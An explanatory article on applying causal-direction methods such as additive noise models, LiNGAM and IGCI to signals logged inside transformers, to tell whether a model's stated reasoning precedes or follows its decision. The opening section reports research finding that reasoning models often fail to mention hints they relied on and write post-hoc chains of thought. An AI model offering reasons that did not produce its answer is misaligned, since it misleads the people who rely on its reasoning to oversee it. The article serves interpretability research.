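# Inferring which computations in a neural network come first from statistics alone

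## What "upstream" means inside a network, and what correlations can show

A large language model usually answers a hard question by writing out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before giving an answer. Sometimes the model uses those steps to reach its answer. It can also compute the answer first and then write steps that fit. The steps may look sensible either way, so a reader often cannot tell whether the reasoning caused the answer or the other way around.

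Statisticians use causal direction methods to infer, from observational data alone, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The usual test cases come from nature, such as altitude and temperature. Someone could apply the same methods to a neural network by logging one internal signal that tracks a reason and another that tracks a decision over many thousands of prompts. Whether the result would be meaningful depends on what "came first" means inside a network, and on how much of the order the network's wiring already determines.

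Evidence supports the worry about made-to-fit reasons. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were given a hint about the answer in the prompt and mentioned relying on it less than 20 percent of the time. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model has determined its answer before the chain of thought begins. Checking the text for logical errors helps little because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a model can write a perfectly consistent chain whether or not the later steps depend on the earlier ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reserves the word "faithful" for explanations that correctly describe the causal computation behind the output.

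### Upstream, defined by intervention

A is upstream of B if changing A, with everything else left to run, can change B. Setting a variable to a chosen value from outside the system is called an intervention. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) uses P(Y | do(x)) for the distribution of Y when an experimenter sets X to x and leaves the rest of the system alone. X causes Y if P(Y | do(x)) differs from P(Y | do(x′)) for some x and x′.

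Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings on a storm, so a low reading predicts a storm well, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. To test whether X causes Y, the intervention must also be "surgical", meaning that it affects Y only through X. A doctor who gives patients an inert drug may speed their recovery through their expectations, even though the drug itself has no effect.

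Networks suit this definition well. A researcher can run a model on a prompt, run it again with one internal value overwritten, and know that nothing else differed at the start. To study refusals, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the activations at a chosen layer (the numbers that the layer puts out) with a fixed value, letting the remaining computation proceed, and comparing how often the model refuses. The paper acknowledges that this is laborious, since it takes many experiments and people have to label the outputs. That labour is one reason to ask what can be learned from records made without intervening.

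A causal graph shows these relations as arrows. An arrow runs from X to Y when X is a direct cause of Y, meaning that setting X to a different value changes Y even when the experimenter holds every other variable in the graph fixed. If X affects Y only through M, the graph is X → M → Y, and M is a mediator. X is still upstream of Y, but changing X has no effect on Y while M is held fixed.

A confounder is a variable that influences both of the variables being compared. Across countries, the number of breeding storks correlates with the number of human births, and Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as the confounder. Confounding can also occur inside a network. Joshi and colleagues describe activations that predict refusals accurately only because another concept, encoded in an earlier layer, causes both. Overwriting the predictive activations would then leave the refusals unchanged.

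### Why a pair of variables carries no arrow

Take an invented record of 100 runs in which two yes-or-no signals, X and Y, come out like this:

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 30 | 10 |
| X off | 20 | 40 |

Suppose X causes Y. X comes on in 40 percent of runs, and Y follows with probability 0.75 when X is on and one third when X is off. Now suppose Y causes X. Y comes on in 50 percent of runs, and X follows with probability 0.6 when Y is on and 0.2 when Y is off. Both accounts reproduce every cell of the table, so more runs would make the cell estimates more precise but wouldn't show which account is right. An experimenter could tell them apart by forcing X on. Y should then come on in 75 percent of runs if X causes Y, and in 50 percent, as before, if Y causes X.

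The particular numbers don't matter, because any joint distribution factors both ways:

P(x) P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y).

Mooij and colleagues show that measuring two variables on a continuous scale is not enough, on its own, to reveal which comes first. For each value of X, Y can be ranked within the values it takes at that X, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. This rank, E, is statistically independent of X, and X and E together determine Y exactly. So Y = f(X, E), which is the form of an effect with one cause and an independent disturbance. The same construction with X and Y swapped gives X = g(Y, E′).

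Two Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables can have the same joint distribution whichever one comes first. Suppose X comes first, with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y equals X plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The formula is from Mooij and colleagues, and the numbers are invented. The joint distribution is the same if Y comes first, with mean 0 and variance 2, and X equals half of Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/2. But if Y is forced to 10, X still averages 0 in the first system and averages 5 in the second.

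The same problem arises with more than two variables. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't fully determine the answers to questions about interventions. A method that infers which of two variables is the cause therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that noise is simply added to a function of the cause, and its result is only as reliable as that assumption.

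### What a third variable adds

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows when other variables can supply the missing direction. For example, two fair coins, A and C, are tossed, and a bell, B, rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent. But among the tosses where the bell rang, A shows heads two thirds of the time overall and every time C shows tails. Two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is fixed. Statisticians call the arrangement A → B ← C a collider, and its pattern of dependence reveals which way the arrows point.

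A chain behaves differently. Let A be a fair coin, let B copy A correctly nine times in ten, and let C copy B correctly nine times in ten. A and C agree 82 percent of the time, but once we know B, A adds no information about C. If C is the coin instead, and B copies C and A copies B with the same accuracy, every probability stays the same. The probabilities are also the same in a fork, where B is the coin and A and C each copy it. So A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent graphs, and we cannot use passive data to distinguish them.

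Verma and Pearl showed that any two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links and the same colliders whose causes are not linked to each other. One such collider can determine the direction of neighbouring links. If the bell wakes a dog, the link between bell and dog has to point towards the dog. If it pointed the other way, the coin and the dog would be independent causes of the bell, but the data would show that they are related.

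The condition that the causes be unlinked is a serious restriction for networks. Once A and C are linked to each other, the independence that revealed the causal direction disappears, and all six orderings of the three mutually linked variables can fit the same data. This happens when a prompt feeds directly into two internal signals and one of those signals also influences the other. Knowing that the prompt came first cuts the six orderings to two, but an investigator still can't tell which signal influences the other.

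Even the coin-and-bell inference depends on assumptions, which *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) sets out for practitioners. One is that the record includes every common cause, which is almost never true of a few dozen signals logged from a network with billions of weights. Another is that independences in the data reflect missing arrows rather than influences that happen to cancel out. Verma and Pearl cite an argument that exact cancellation has probability zero. That seems reasonable for natural parameters set without regard to one another, but perhaps less so for weights that training has adjusted together.

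The number of candidate graphs also grows very fast with the number of variables. Six variables allow more than three million graphs, according to *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience*. In *Causal Structure Learning*, Squires and Uhler (2022) explain that observational data alone can identify only a class of equivalent graphs, which interventions can narrow.

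### Transformers, and the signals researchers read from them

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token position collect information from others, and a second step transforms each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residuals of a regression. Its final state determines the probabilities of the next token.

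A single number in the stream is rarely interpretable on its own, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to a recognisable property, such as French text or a request for something dangerous. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, so researchers don't have to choose the properties in advance.

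Probes and sparse autoencoders both produce columns of numbers that a causal direction method can take as input, and both read a network's activations without changing them. Joshi and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not whether the model uses it. They cite work in which a probe decoded a property well, but steering along the same direction (adding the corresponding vector to the activations as the model runs) did not reliably change behaviour.

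### The order that comes free with the architecture

A transformer's wiring rules out many influences before anyone collects data. Number the layers from the bottom up and the token positions from left to right, and write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ. In models that generate text, attention looks only backwards, so

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a function of h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t).

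Each step of influence goes up one layer and either stays at the same position or moves right, so h(ℓ, t) can affect h(m, s) within one pass only if m is greater than ℓ and s is at least t. For example, the state at layer 5, position 10 may influence the state at layer 8, position 12. It can't influence the state at layer 8, position 7, because that would require moving left, and that state can't influence it, because that would require moving down. If those two states correlate, the correlation comes from a shared source further back in the network or in the text itself. This kind of order is called a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

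During generation, information can also pass from late layers to early ones. The model samples a token from the probabilities at the last position, and that token becomes the input at the bottom of the stack at the next position. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the chain of thought as a transformer's only way to pass information from later layers to earlier ones.

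The sampled token is a narrow mediator because a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it holds thousands of numbers. Overwriting the token blocks the downward route at that point, but attention still lets deeper layers at later positions read the earlier hidden states directly.

The order of the text does not establish whether a model's stated reason came before its decision. The words of the answer cannot have influenced reasoning that was written before them, but the decision behind those words may form inside the network, and sometimes be readable there, before the first word of reasoning appears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations in a single pass, and get 4,490 for the 1B version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and 11,662 for the 27B version. That leaves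 room for a reason and a decision to both form within one pass, in either order, with no text in between.

In some newer designs, hidden states at one position can reach the lowest layers of the next without passing through a sampled token. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) feeds the top-layer state from the previous position back into the input along with the sampled token, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also adds paths from the previous position's individual sublayers. Position still determines the order of computation in these models.

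Looped transformers, a milder departure, run the same layers several times before emitting a token. The machine-learning writer Raschka observes that this adds hidden computation, just as ordinary layers do. Layer numbering then has to account for each pass through the stack, because the model uses the same weights more than once.

Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses this kind of recurrence, along with the company's reply that it had limited the extent. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If looping is the only change, an analyst can still order Astra's computations by layer and position after unrolling the loops.

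### What layer and position leave open

This scheme does not order two features in the same layer. At a single position, both are read from the same vector, and neither can act on the other at that layer. A feature can also appear in more than one layer, so the order can depend on which appearance is meant. If one feature appears at layers 6 and 20 and another appears at layer 12, the first could be upstream of the second at layer 6 and downstream of it at layer 20.

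Using the network's order of computation also requires knowing the layer and token position of each variable. An analyst given only two columns headed "reason" and "decision" cannot use that order to tell which comes first. Averaging a feature over all the tokens of a response causes much the same problem, because it mixes states from before and after the moment of interest.

Even when an earlier step can influence a later one, it may not do so. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* distinguishes stepwise reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, from skip-step reasoning, where the model computes the last step directly from the input. As a hypothetical example, a model must double a number and then add one. Given 3, it writes 6 and then 7. If an experimenter changes the 6 to an 8, a stepwise model then writes 9, but a skip-step model still writes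 7. Without the change, both models write the same text. *RFEval* (2026) runs a similar test on large reasoning models, inserting altered reasoning and checking whether the stance of the later reasoning or of the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* injects errors into the chain of thought and finds that the chain's causal role depends on task difficulty, so a result for one kind of question may not apply to another.

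## Altitude and temperature, and the direction of cause in noisy data

High weather stations are colder than low ones. We know that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, because carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers its reading, while warming it doesn't raise its altitude. Mooij and colleagues use this pair to ask how a statistician could identify the cause from two unlabelled columns of numbers, one for altitude and one for mean temperature. One popular approach relies on an assumption about noise.

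### Regressing in both directions

Altitude doesn't fix a station's temperature exactly. Latitude, distance from the sea and local shade matter too, and a statistician who has no record of them treats their combined effect as noise. The additive noise model assumes that

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X.

The function f can be almost any curve. The stricter assumption is independence, which means that a station's altitude gives no information about its noise, including the noise's sign and typical size. As altitude changes, the distribution of temperatures therefore moves up or down without changing shape. The distribution of altitudes at a given temperature usually does change shape as temperature changes. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, Y is tanh(X), an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, plus noise. A value of Y on the steep middle of the curve narrows X down well,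 but a value on the flat ends leaves a wider range of X possible.

Patrik Hoyer and colleagues turned this asymmetry into a test in 2009. In the general form that Mooij and colleagues give, it has four steps:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and another that predicts X from Y.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values. What remains is the regression residual for each direction.
3. Measure how far each residual depends on the variable used to predict it, with a score that responds to any kind of dependence and not only to correlation.
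4. Choose as the cause whichever predictor has the more nearly independent residual.

Unless the two scores tie, the last step picks a direction even if neither fits the model. A stricter test would reject both directions when both scores exceed a threshold. Mooij and colleagues don't do this because errors in the fitted curve also create some dependence, and they knew of no theory for calculating how much to allow for. They instead assume that exactly one direction fits, and prove that under this assumption a version of the method finds the right direction with enough data.

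A small invented example shows the test at work. X and N are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. The four combinations are equally likely:

| X | N | Y | Forward residual, Y − X | Backward residual, X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The best prediction of Y from X is X itself, and the residual is +1 or −1 equally often whatever X is. In the other direction, the best prediction of X from Y is Y/2. That residual is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Its size depends on Y, so the test correctly picks X as the cause. But the backward residual is uncorrelated with Y, so a check for correlation alone would have missed this dependence.

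### Why straight lines and bell curves hide the direction

Replacing the two coins with Gaussian variables of equal variance gives the earlier example that fits either order. Y is still X + N and the backward residual is still (X − N)/2, but the sum and difference of two such Gaussians are independent, so both directions pass the test.

A plot of N against X shows why. Independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, and taking the sum and the difference amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) states the general result that rotating independent standard Gaussian sources leaves their distribution unchanged. The coins instead form the four corners of a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner, so a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical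 position.

So the symmetry requires both a linear f and Gaussian variables. If f is nonlinear, Hoyer and colleagues proved that the direction of cause can be identified from the data except in special cases. If f is linear, non-Gaussian data are enough to identify it, which is the basis of LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model.

### LiNGAM, and how it orders many variables

LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of earlier variables plus its own noise term, and that the noise terms are non-Gaussian and independent of one another. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) relies on a theorem by Darmois and Skitovich. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, then any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. When Y = aX + N, X and N both appear in Y and in the residual from predicting X with Y. If either is non-Gaussian, that residual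 must depend on Y.

With many variables, the algorithm looks for one that no other variable in the set influences. It regresses all the others on each candidate in turn and picks the candidate that is independent of every resulting residual. It then subtracts that variable's effect from the rest and repeats the search on what is left. Shimizu and colleagues give this system as an example, where the e's are noise terms:

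- x₂ = e₂
- x₁ = 1.5x₂ + e₁
- x₃ = 0.8x₁ − 1.5x₂ + e₃

Regressing x₁ on x₂ leaves the residual e₁, and regressing x₃ on x₂ leaves 0.8e₁ + e₃. Neither residual contains e₂, so x₂ comes first. The second residual is 0.8 times the first plus e₃, so x₁ comes next and x₃ last.

This procedure is useful for trained networks because, unlike the inference from colliders, it does not assume that influences never cancel. If we change the −1.5 in the last line to −1.2, the direct effect of x₂ on x₃ exactly offsets its effect through x₁, and x₂ and x₃ become independent. A method that looks for colliders would then wrongly infer that x₃ influences x₁, because x₂ and x₃ are unrelated but both linked to x₁. The LiNGAM algorithm still recovers the right order, because x₁ and x₃ share e₁.

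The guarantee holds for unlimited data that follow the model exactly. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (Suzuki, 2026) points out that the algorithm never reconsiders a variable once it has placed it, so an early mistake caused by limited data can affect every later choice. A hidden common cause makes the noise terms depend on one another, so there may be no order that leaves independent residuals. Suzuki's alternative compares complete orders and keeps the one that leaves the least dependence among the residuals. In many simulations with hidden common causes, it recovers the correct order more often than the standard algorithms.

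### How often the methods are right on real data

To see whether these assumptions hold in real data, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets, in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics, and gave reasons for the true direction of each. The collection, usually called the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, now holds 108. It includes the horsepower and fuel consumption of cars, and the age and height of people. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, call it the only widely accepted real-world data set for the problem.

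Hoyer's additive-noise method was among the best that Mooij and colleagues tried. It got 63 ± 10 percent of the directions right, compared with 50 percent by chance. Its AUC, which is higher when a method assigns more confidence to its correct answers, was 0.74 ± 0.05, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Mooij and colleagues concluded that some methods can distinguish cause from effect, but that statistically significant results would need more pairs.

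Later results for additive noise depend heavily on the implementation. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) replaced the independence test with a faster one and got 39.7 percent. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports 66.3 percent on 98 pairs for its better variant, which compares likelihoods. The pairs its test left undecided had an average correlation of 0.49. The paper attributes the undecided cases to strong linear relations, for which the theory predicts difficulty.

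Newer methods do better. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (Daniušis, 2026) compares eleven methods, of which GRCI was the most accurate. GRCI lets the size of the noise vary with the cause: Y = f(X) + g(X)N. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a transformer trained on synthetic causal systems to output the causal arrows directly. The transformer got 78 of 102 pairs right, but its score drops when pairs from the same source count for less, as they do in the benchmark's official weighting.

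Published scores are hard to compare because papers use different subsets of pairs and different rules. Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, reran several methods and required an answer on every pair. SLOPE, which prefers the direction that gives the shorter description of the data, scored a weighted 77.2 percent. Its published score is 82.4 percent, which Stienstra nearly reproduced by leaving out the pairs on which SLOPE had declined to answer. A crude method that sorts one variable by the other and runs the result through an ordinary file compressor scored 76.0 percent on the same pairs as the 77.2 percent run.

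| Method | Comparison | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRCI | Daniušis | 99 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| FoundCause | Blöbaum and colleagues | 102 | 76.5 | 68.4 |
| SLOPE | Stienstra | 100 | 73.0 | 77.2 |
| SLOPPY, a relative of SLOPE | Blöbaum and colleagues | 102 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Additive noise (RESIT) | Daniušis | 99 | 52.5 | 62.0 |
| DirectLiNGAM | Blöbaum and colleagues | 102 | 49.0 | 49.8 |

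These figures are imprecise because they come from only about 100 pairs. The 95 percent interval for GRCI's unweighted score runs from 71 to 87, and most methods in that comparison have overlapping intervals. LiNGAM scores at chance, probably because few of the relations are linear.

The top score, from GRCI, should also be treated with caution. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, advise this because GRCI requires training on the benchmark itself. Their main comparison covers only methods with publicly available code and does not include GRCI. Among its 21 entries, SLOPE has the highest accuracy, at 73.3 percent, and additive noise gets 60.4 percent.

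*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) reports 96 percent accuracy, far above all of these figures. The method trains one small network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, then takes the direction learned faster as the causal one. The 96 percent is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In Tamim's own plot, the vast majority of pairs score near zero, which means the method found almost no difference between the two directions. Always giving the more common answer would already be right 72.2 percent of the time.

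Some of the success on this benchmark may have little to do with mechanisms. Brogueira and Figueiredo note that its causes are more often discrete than its effects, although their own method keeps its AUC when they drop the pairs with few distinct values. Daniušis included a control rule that ignores the relationship between the two variables and compares only how tightly each one's values cluster. It was right for 26.3 percent of the pairs, so the opposite rule would have been right for about 74 percent, more than any method in that comparison except GRCI. Nobody could have known in advance to reverse the rule, but the result suggests that the individual variables in these pairs contain clues to the direction of cause, and signals from a network may not contain the same clues.

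Good methods seem to get around three in four of these pairs right. Stienstra's compressor was more accurate on the half of the pairs where its confidence was highest, with a weighted accuracy of 88.4 percent. Errors add up for someone who wants to order several signals. If each pairwise judgment were right 75 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three judgments among three signals would be right only 42 percent of the time.

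A wrong assumption can also make a method do worse than chance. Daniušis lists results on simulated pairs where the type of noise is known. RESIT, which assumes additive noise, got every pair right when the noise was additive, but only 5 percent right when the noise multiplied the signal. Whether to trust such a method on a network therefore depends on what the network's noise is like.

### What would count as noise in a network

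A forward pass adds no noise, apart from tiny rounding differences, because the weights and the prompt determine every activation. Sampling tokens adds randomness during generation, but if X and Y come from a single pass, all their variation across a log of runs comes from differences between the prompts. Some methods for inferring the direction of cause are designed for noise-free relations.

This alone doesn't rule out an additive noise model. The noise in the altitude example isn't truly random either, since it stands for latitude, the sea and everything else that affects temperature but wasn't recorded. Mooij and colleagues start from Y = f(X, U₁, …, Uₘ), where the U's are all the other causes of Y, and require X to be independent of all of them. In a network, the U's are whatever else in the prompt affects Y without going through X.

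That independence is unlikely, because the network computes X from the same prompt. Suppose X is a feature for dangerous requests and Y is a signal for refusing. A hostile tone might push the model towards refusal directly and also activate the danger feature. Tone is then a confounder, because it affects X and is also part of the "noise" in Y. Even if the two signals depended on separate sentences, the sentences in a natural prompt tend to be correlated.

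This can badly mislead the test, as an invented example shows. A prompt contains two independent facts, P and Q, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. An early layer computes X = P + Q. A later layer reads Q from the prompt again and subtracts it, so Y = X − Q. Overwriting X with a value 2 higher raises Y by 2, so X is upstream of Y. In the log, however, Y always equals P, so X = Y + Q, with Q independent of Y. These are the statistics of the two coins with the names swapped, so the test wrongly reports that Y causes X, and adding more prompts only strengthens that result.

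The test also picks Y as the cause without exact cancellation. If the later layer adds Q instead, then Y = P + 2Q, which takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3. Each of these determines X, so a flexible regression predicts X from Y with a residual of zero. Predicting Y from X leaves a residual of 0 when X is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when X is 0, so the test again picks Y.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but it computes that output from the same stream, so nothing makes the added term independent of the earlier value, as an additive noise model requires. Sparse autoencoder features are zero most of the time, so they meet LiNGAM's condition that the data be non-Gaussian, but they don't meet its condition that the noise terms be independent.

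Confounding may matter less than this suggests. In Daniušis's results, RESIT got 78 percent of one set of simulated pairs right, and 82 percent of a similar set with a confounder added. Mooij and colleagues also found that some methods did reasonably well with a hidden confounder. But those simulations also included independent noise, whereas in a single forward pass the shared prompt is the only source of variation.

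A log will also contain pairs where neither signal influences the other. Stienstra simulated 500 direct links and 500 pairs that had only a hidden common cause. SLOPE's confidence was slightly higher for the second kind, so it can't be used to flag confounded pairs. The compressor's score separated the two kinds, with a median of 0.082 for direct links and 0.013 for confounded pairs. But it may not reliably detect confounding inside a network, because it is erratic when there is no noise. On noise-free relations, where Stienstra expected the compressor to be right half the time, it was right 78 percent of the time for a tanh curve and never for a cubic.

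Errors in reading a network's signals can reverse the inferred direction of cause. Mooij and colleagues assume no measurement error, but probes are imperfect. Suppose Y copies X exactly and the probe for X makes errors that are independent of both. The recorded X then equals Y plus independent noise, which is the pattern expected if Y caused X. If the probe for Y made these errors instead, the inferred direction would be correct, but only by luck.

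An investigator who writes the prompts could try to supply the missing noise. If X is read at the tenth token and Y at the twentieth, random text in between can affect Y but not X. The first ten tokens remain a problem because they make X vary and can also affect Y by other routes. The test isn't needed here anyway, since the token positions already rule out any influence of Y on X. It would be needed for two features at the same position, where every token up to that point can affect both. To find a part of the prompt that affects only one of them, the investigator would have to change the prompt and see which features change, which is already an intervention.

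## Inferring direction when there is no noise

If Y is an exact one-to-one function of X, a flexible regression predicts each variable perfectly from the other. Both residuals are then zero, so the additive noise test can't identify the direction. Signals from a single, noise-free forward pass come close to this case. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for such relations called information-geometric causal inference (IGCI). It doesn't need noise because it compares how the values of the two variables are distributed.

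### Cause and mechanism as separate choices

IGCI assumes that if X causes Y, the distribution of X and the function f that turns X into Y have separate origins, so the shape of one gives no information about the shape of the other. Researchers call this the independence of cause and mechanism. It differs from statistical independence between two variables because f is a fixed function.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates the idea with a ball track. A ball starts somewhere on a slope (X), rolls down, and passes light barriers that measure its speed on the flat (Y). An experimenter can change the starting positions without touching the track, or alter the track and keep the same starting positions. Changing the distribution of speeds without also changing how starting position depends on speed is much harder, because it requires coordinated changes to both the positions and the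 track. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explains that the backward direction usually lacks this independence because the distribution of the effect and the backward relation each depend on both the cause and the mechanism.

### The slope score

To apply IGCI, an analyst first rescales both variables so that each runs from 0 to 1. The score for "X causes Y" is the average of the logarithm of f's slope over the data:

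C(X→Y) = ∫ log|f′(x)| p(x) dx,

where p(x) is the density of X. Without noise, the score for the other direction is the same number with the opposite sign. IGCI takes the direction with the lower score as causal.

To estimate the score from real data, the analyst sorts the points by X, computes the slope between each pair of neighbours, and averages the logarithms of the slopes. For example, take Y = X² at X = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The four slopes are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. They average 1, because Y rises by 1 over a distance of 1, but their logarithms average −0.22, because a slope below 1 lowers the average logarithm more than a slope equally far above 1 raises it. If X is uniform on [0, 1], the exact score is ln 2 − 1 = −0.31, and the score for the other direction is +0.31, so IGCI correctly picks X as the cause.

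The same reasoning gives a negative score for any curve other than a straight line, provided that the data don't concentrate where the curve is steep. This condition comes from the independence of cause and mechanism, which implies that the average log slope over the data is about the same as the average over the whole interval. Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of this step the most delicate part of their theory.

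The effect's values then cluster where f is flat. With X uniform and Y = X², half of the data fall in the lowest quarter of Y's range, which is also where the inverse function, √Y, is steepest. If Y were the cause, it would be a coincidence that its distribution peaked where its mechanism was steep. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes a general pattern in which the irregularities of the cause and of the mechanism add up in the effect instead of partly cancelling.

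Mooij and colleagues write the score in a simpler form, H(Y) − H(X), where H is differential entropy, a measure of how evenly a variable spreads over its range. IGCI therefore picks the more evenly spread variable as the cause. Shuffling each column separately would destroy every link between X and Y, but the result from this form would stay the same.

### Results on real pairs

Daniušis and colleagues tested IGCI on an early version of the Tübingen collection with 51 pairs of variables. IGCI got 78 percent of the directions right, or 76 percent when they rescaled the variables to equal variance instead of equal range. They also tested it on water levels from 22 German cities on the Rhine, measured every 15 minutes from 1990 to 2008. Upstream levels influence downstream ones, so the true order is known. After they shifted the series to allow for the water's travel time, IGCI got 189 of the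 231 pairs of cities right, or 82 percent. Each city appears in 21 of these pairs, so they provide less evidence than 231 independent pairs would.

Mooij and colleagues later retested the original versions of IGCI on 100 pairs and found them better than chance, but by a smaller margin than before. They suggest that the larger collection and stricter weighting of related pairs explain the difference. With variables rescaled to [0, 1], adding a little noise to the data reduced accuracy to chance. IGCI also did badly on simulated pairs with very little noise, where it should have done best, probably because many of the functions were nearly linear or not one-to-one.

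One of the best variants in that study only compares each variable's standard deviation with its range. Mooij and colleagues conclude that IGCI seems to pick up features of the data that point in the causal direction in some settings and in the opposite direction in others. They call its success on the real pairs "somewhat of a mystery".

### A mechanism that flattens its own input

The squared variable shows how the same function can give either answer. Suppose Y is still X², but X now has density 2x, so that high values are more common than low ones. The score becomes

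∫ ln(2x) · 2x dx = ln 2 − 1/2 = +0.19,

and IGCI wrongly picks Y. The causal relation hasn't changed, and overwriting X would still change Y in the same way. But the data now concentrate where the curve is steep. The steep part spreads the crowded values apart, and Y comes out exactly uniform.

IGCI can get the direction wrong for any continuous distribution of X that isn't uniform. If f maps each value of X to the fraction of the data below it, Y is uniform and IGCI infers that Y causes X. IGCI also gets the direction wrong whenever f makes Y more evenly spread than X, even if Y isn't uniform.

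Daniušis and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulations. With Y = X² and no noise, IGCI was right in all 100 runs when X was uniform, and in none when X followed a bell curve centred on 1, where the function is steepest. It did better with functions that bend irregularly, and was right in 85 to 100 percent of runs for every distribution of X they tried. They argue that when the slope fluctuates a lot and X has many irregular peaks, the peaks are unlikely to line up consistently with the steep parts of the function. This is reasonable if nothing has matched the function to the distribution, but training might do that in a neural network.

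IGCI's result also depends on how the investigator samples the prompts. Suppose a log contains runs in which Y is a one-to-one function of X. If the investigator keeps a subset of runs in which X is uniformly distributed, IGCI infers that X comes first. If the investigator instead keeps a subset in which Y is uniformly distributed, IGCI infers that Y comes first, even though the network's weights are the same.

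*Variation-Based Cause Effect Identification* (ben Salem, Barsim and Yang, 2022) relies on the same assumption and has the same problem. Its method reweights the data to change the distribution of the supposed cause, refits the prediction, and chooses the direction in which the prediction changes less. But if the relation is exact and one-to-one, a flexible model with enough data will learn the same curve after any reweighting, in both directions.

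### Whether training fits weights to their inputs

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes a layer's weights by adding terms proportional to the inputs it received. The weights therefore carry information about the distribution of their inputs, so the independence assumption does not strictly hold. The effect on IGCI depends on how strong the dependence is and whether it makes the activations more or less even.

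Several studies find that a layer's weights clearly depend on the statistics of its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), the main axes of the first-layer weights stay close to those of the image data throughout training. This holds even when the labels are random, so it doesn't require a meaningful task. *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop* (2021) finds that changes in a layer's weights in image networks closely match the correlations among its inputs at first, and that the match slowly declines. Randomly rearranged weights match poorly.

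Language models provide similar evidence. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) compares the directions in which a six-layer transformer's activations vary most with those in which its gradients vary most. These gradients measure how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in the activations. The two sets of directions align well, so the later computation seems to be most sensitive in the directions where its input varies most. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) tracks the alignment between weights and incoming activations in transformers with 1.9 billion parameters, because this alignment affects the size of the outputs.

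*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) provides the evidence on the other side by comparing the weights of each layer with those of the next. A little alignment appears in the strongest directions soon after training begins and then fades. This suggests that successive mechanisms may be fairly independent of each other. But IGCI requires a mechanism to be independent of its input, and two layers with unrelated weights could each still be adapted to the activations they receive.

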